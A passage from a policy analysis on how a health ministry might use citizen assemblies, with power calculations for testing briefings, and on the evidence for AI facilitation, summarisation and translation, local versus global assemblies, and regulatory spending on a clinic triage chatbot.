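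n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share in favour and d is the difference the organiser wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it will detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. With p near 50% and d at 10 percentage points, n is about 392.

That figure assumes that participants answer independently, but people who have spent a weekend talking to each other don't. If they meet in groups of 16 and the correlation within groups is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.05 = 1.75. Each version then needs about 686 people, or 43 groups. The whole test would need nearly 1,400 participants, far more than most mini-publics have.

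The ministry would have to recruit even more people, because some would drop out. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) recruited 1,465 people through a paid online panel, and 1,173 finished in groups of three. With the same 20% loss, the ministry would need to recruit about 1,700. The study's sample gave it over 80% power to detect small-to-moderate effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. A 10-point difference near 50% is a smaller effect, at 0.2 standard deviations.

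If the test finds no significant difference, the ministry still can't call the briefing neutral. Even if support were identical in the two halves, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way, so the briefing could have shifted a 52% majority without the test detecting it.

A cheaper option is to try both versions on about 800 people who watch or listen on their own, before the assembly meets. But in Tanzania, an information film had no detectable effect on opinions until people also travelled to the city and deliberated. So a briefing might look harmless in this trial and still steer a discussion, for instance by giving one side its best examples.

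With 50 members, or 25 per version, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, so the assembly should use the two briefings another way. Half the members could start with each version, then swap and list what the other had left out or played down. Experts from both sides could respond to that list in front of everyone. Members could also say privately whether they thought the briefing favored one side, and the final report could show which arguments people on each side found most persuasive. These steps would give members a chance to notice the framing and correct for it, though they would not measure its effect.

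### Facilitating, summarising and translating with AI

An assembly in several languages needs people to interpret, facilitate and write up the results, so organisers are tempted to use AI for all three tasks. The evidence is strongest for facilitation. Stanford's online platform ran the company forums' discussions without human facilitators, and it can also point out arguments that a group has neglected.

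In a trial in Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on this platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal used an audio-only version and mostly confirmed the Finnish findings, despite more technical difficulties. Both results come from a summary by Gelauff and colleagues, who designed the platform. Similar shifts in opinion also don't show that people listened to each other equally well. Still, the Nepali result is encouraging for places with poor internet connections.

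British evidence supports the same conclusion. Nesta, an innovation charity, held 36 workshops on AI in public services in 2025 and randomly assigned 280 people to attend online or in person. It found no evidence that meeting in person was better. But with 140 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more in answers to a yes-or-no question.

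People can miss much of an online discussion. According to the platform's own records, people assigned to the Nepali discussion attended an average of about 70 of the scheduled 90 minutes. In a Tunisian event on waste management, the average was about half of the five hours. The ministry could reduce this loss by having members use the software together at a clinic or school, which would also help people who lack a phone or a quiet room.

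AI summaries are riskier because they can change what a group appears to have said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 AI models on 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. General-purpose AI models were also poor at judging the summaries' quality, and the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. Newer models may do better, but the ministry should not assume from a US study that they will do so in Chichewa.

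Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that when contributions come in several languages, summaries often adopt the framing of the majority-language speakers. If 45 members spoke Chichewa and five spoke Tumbuka, for example, a summary might turn the Tumbuka speakers' complaint about interpreters into a general wish for "better access". No established international standard exists for certifying the tools that produce these summaries.

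Some researchers choose a few of the participants' own statements instead of rewriting them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule called justified representation. If 50 members are to choose five statements, the rule requires that whenever ten of them agree on a statement, at least one of those ten supports something on the final list. Two very popular statements might meet this requirement, and the other three could then be anything. A stricter version therefore requires each chosen statement to represent roughly the same number of people. Neither version guarantees anything to a minority of three, so the report should still let individuals add a dissent.

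AI can also draft a joint statement and revise it until most participants approve. In published tests of one such system, the Habermas Machine, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that approval doesn't show that people reasoned their way to common ground, because the system may just have found wording that nobody objects to. A statement like "Clinics should use AI responsibly" would win wide approval without resolving any disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which a human facilitator edits the draft before sharing it. That gives the facilitator some of the power that discussion leaders had in São Tomé, so members should still approve the final text privately.

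In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools that help people deliberate from tools that do it for them. They approve of live translation and captions that let members respond to each other directly. They object to giving a transcript to a language model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". This test is useful, although a live translator that makes frequent mistakes would also fail it.

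None of these trials tested live AI translation in a language with little training data, so the ministry should rely on human interpreters. An AI translator would be especially unsuitable when members are judging whether another AI model handles Chichewa correctly, since both may have the same gaps. The ministry could test a translator on 100 medical sentences and have bilingual nurses check the results. Even if the nurses found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%, or dozens over a weekend in which several thousand sentences are translated.

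Replacing the members with AI would save the most money, but it would defeat the purpose of collecting public input. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents based on the South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors and gave them the same surveys. It found that agents can appear to deliberate without matching the population's opinions or changing their views through discussion. Real patients can also raise problems that the questionnaire omits, and the chatbot will affect them regardless of what an agent says.

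### Local assemblies or a global one

Verhulst and Chwalisz want funding for public input to go mainly to local and regional assemblies. They argue that no global authority could enforce a global assembly's recommendations. Their main example is the Global Assembly on climate, which met around the time of the 2021 UN climate summit. Its declaration included seven broad one-sentence statements, such as a call for governments to uphold the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to identify any concrete effect the assembly had. A local assembly can deal with hospitals or schools that its members know, and can address someone who runs them.

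In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, which no city can settle. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but each can leave to catch a hare alone, and then the others go hungry. The stag represents a shared slowdown, and the hare a temporary lead. With two hunters, each should stay if the chance that the other stays is greater than the value of a hare divided by the value of a share of the stag. If the hare is worth 4 and the share is worth 10, the threshold is 40%.

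Trust can therefore change the outcome, and Landemore and Tang think an assembly could help build it. Companies bring in the outside evaluators who could check whether they were keeping to a slower pace, and also define the risk thresholds those evaluators use, so the checks are unlikely to reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and states could be a more credible witness. Where to set the thresholds also depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and citizens have a good claim to be heard on that.

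The argument depends on rivals preferring a shared slowdown. If a government values racing while others hold back at 15, more than the 10 from cooperating, the game is no longer a stag hunt, and greater trust would not make that government slow down. Trump's remark suggests he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang's argument may therefore fail for the governments whose agreement matters most, even if it holds for many companies.

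Landemore and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizen participation in global decisions, had earlier argued for a permanent global assembly. Their article for Democracy Without Borders cites Irish assemblies that led to referendums and a French one that influenced a climate law. In both countries, though, a national government had asked for the advice and could put it to parliament or the voters. The United Nations has no equivalent power over AI companies.

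Smaller importing countries may also have no members in a global assembly. Malawi has about one in 400 of the world's people, so a 100-person assembly drawn in proportion to population would probably include nobody from there. Such an assembly might reach a wise view on catastrophic risk, but it would be a poor source of advice on triage in Malawian clinics.

The two proposals therefore mostly concern different decisions. The health ministry should ask its own patients about the chatbot. An assembly on the pace of frontier AI would have to be international, and its organisers should first get the governments and companies that control that pace to commit to replying. The "docking points" of the Citizens' Track, which Wilson helped design, could carry local findings to international meetings, but local assemblies would still have to produce findings specific enough to pass on.

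Some local discussions can be open conversations instead of assemblies. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) describes conversations that last an hour and a half to three hours and are open to anyone. A clinic could hold one in its waiting room. This would help the ministry find out what people worry about, but it should not report how many participants supported the chatbot, because they chose to attend and were not selected to represent the public.

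### What else the money could buy

A critic who accepts all of this might still prefer to spend the money on regulators, courts or patients' groups. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* gives examples that support this view, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, a British algorithm for marking school exams and a Dutch system for detecting fraud. It attributes the harm to a lack of safeguards, independent oversight and effective redress. A citizens' jury could have objected to automated debt collection in principle, but someone who receives a false debt notice needs a lawyer or an official who can cancel it.

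The published accounts of Snohomish County and the Stanford platform report people and hours but not costs, so a rough comparison has to use time. An assembly of 50 members who each give 25 hours takes 1,250 hours. A framing test with 1,372 people over a 12-hour weekend would take about 16,500 hours, 13 times as many. A one-hour briefing watched at home by 784 people would take 784 hours. For a single hospital's software, even the assembly is probably excessive, and a few open conversations plus a meeting with patients' groups would be more proportionate. A national contract that affects millions of patients could justify both the assembly and the trial of the briefings.

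Online meetings save on travel, venues and accommodation, but recruitment remains a fixed cost. Patients without internet access also need a device, a connection and sometimes childcare. The ministry should get quotes for both formats before assuming that online meetings are a cheaper way to include the people it most needs to hear from.

Regulators and assemblies also do different work. An inspector can establish that a chatbot causes 47 unnecessary trips for each extra emergency it catches, but not whether patients find that acceptable. An assembly can answer that question, but it disbands after its report, while an inspector can return every month. Patients' groups can keep pressing for a rule long after the minister and assembly members have stopped working on it, though they may mainly represent patients who are already organised.

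If a ministry can afford only one of these, it should usually pay for inspection. Most of the countries that Adams and colleagues assessed have no independent oversight body, and a limit on missed emergencies doesn't protect anyone unless someone counts them. Once someone is counting them, an assembly becomes much better value, because its members can set a limit that an official will enforce.
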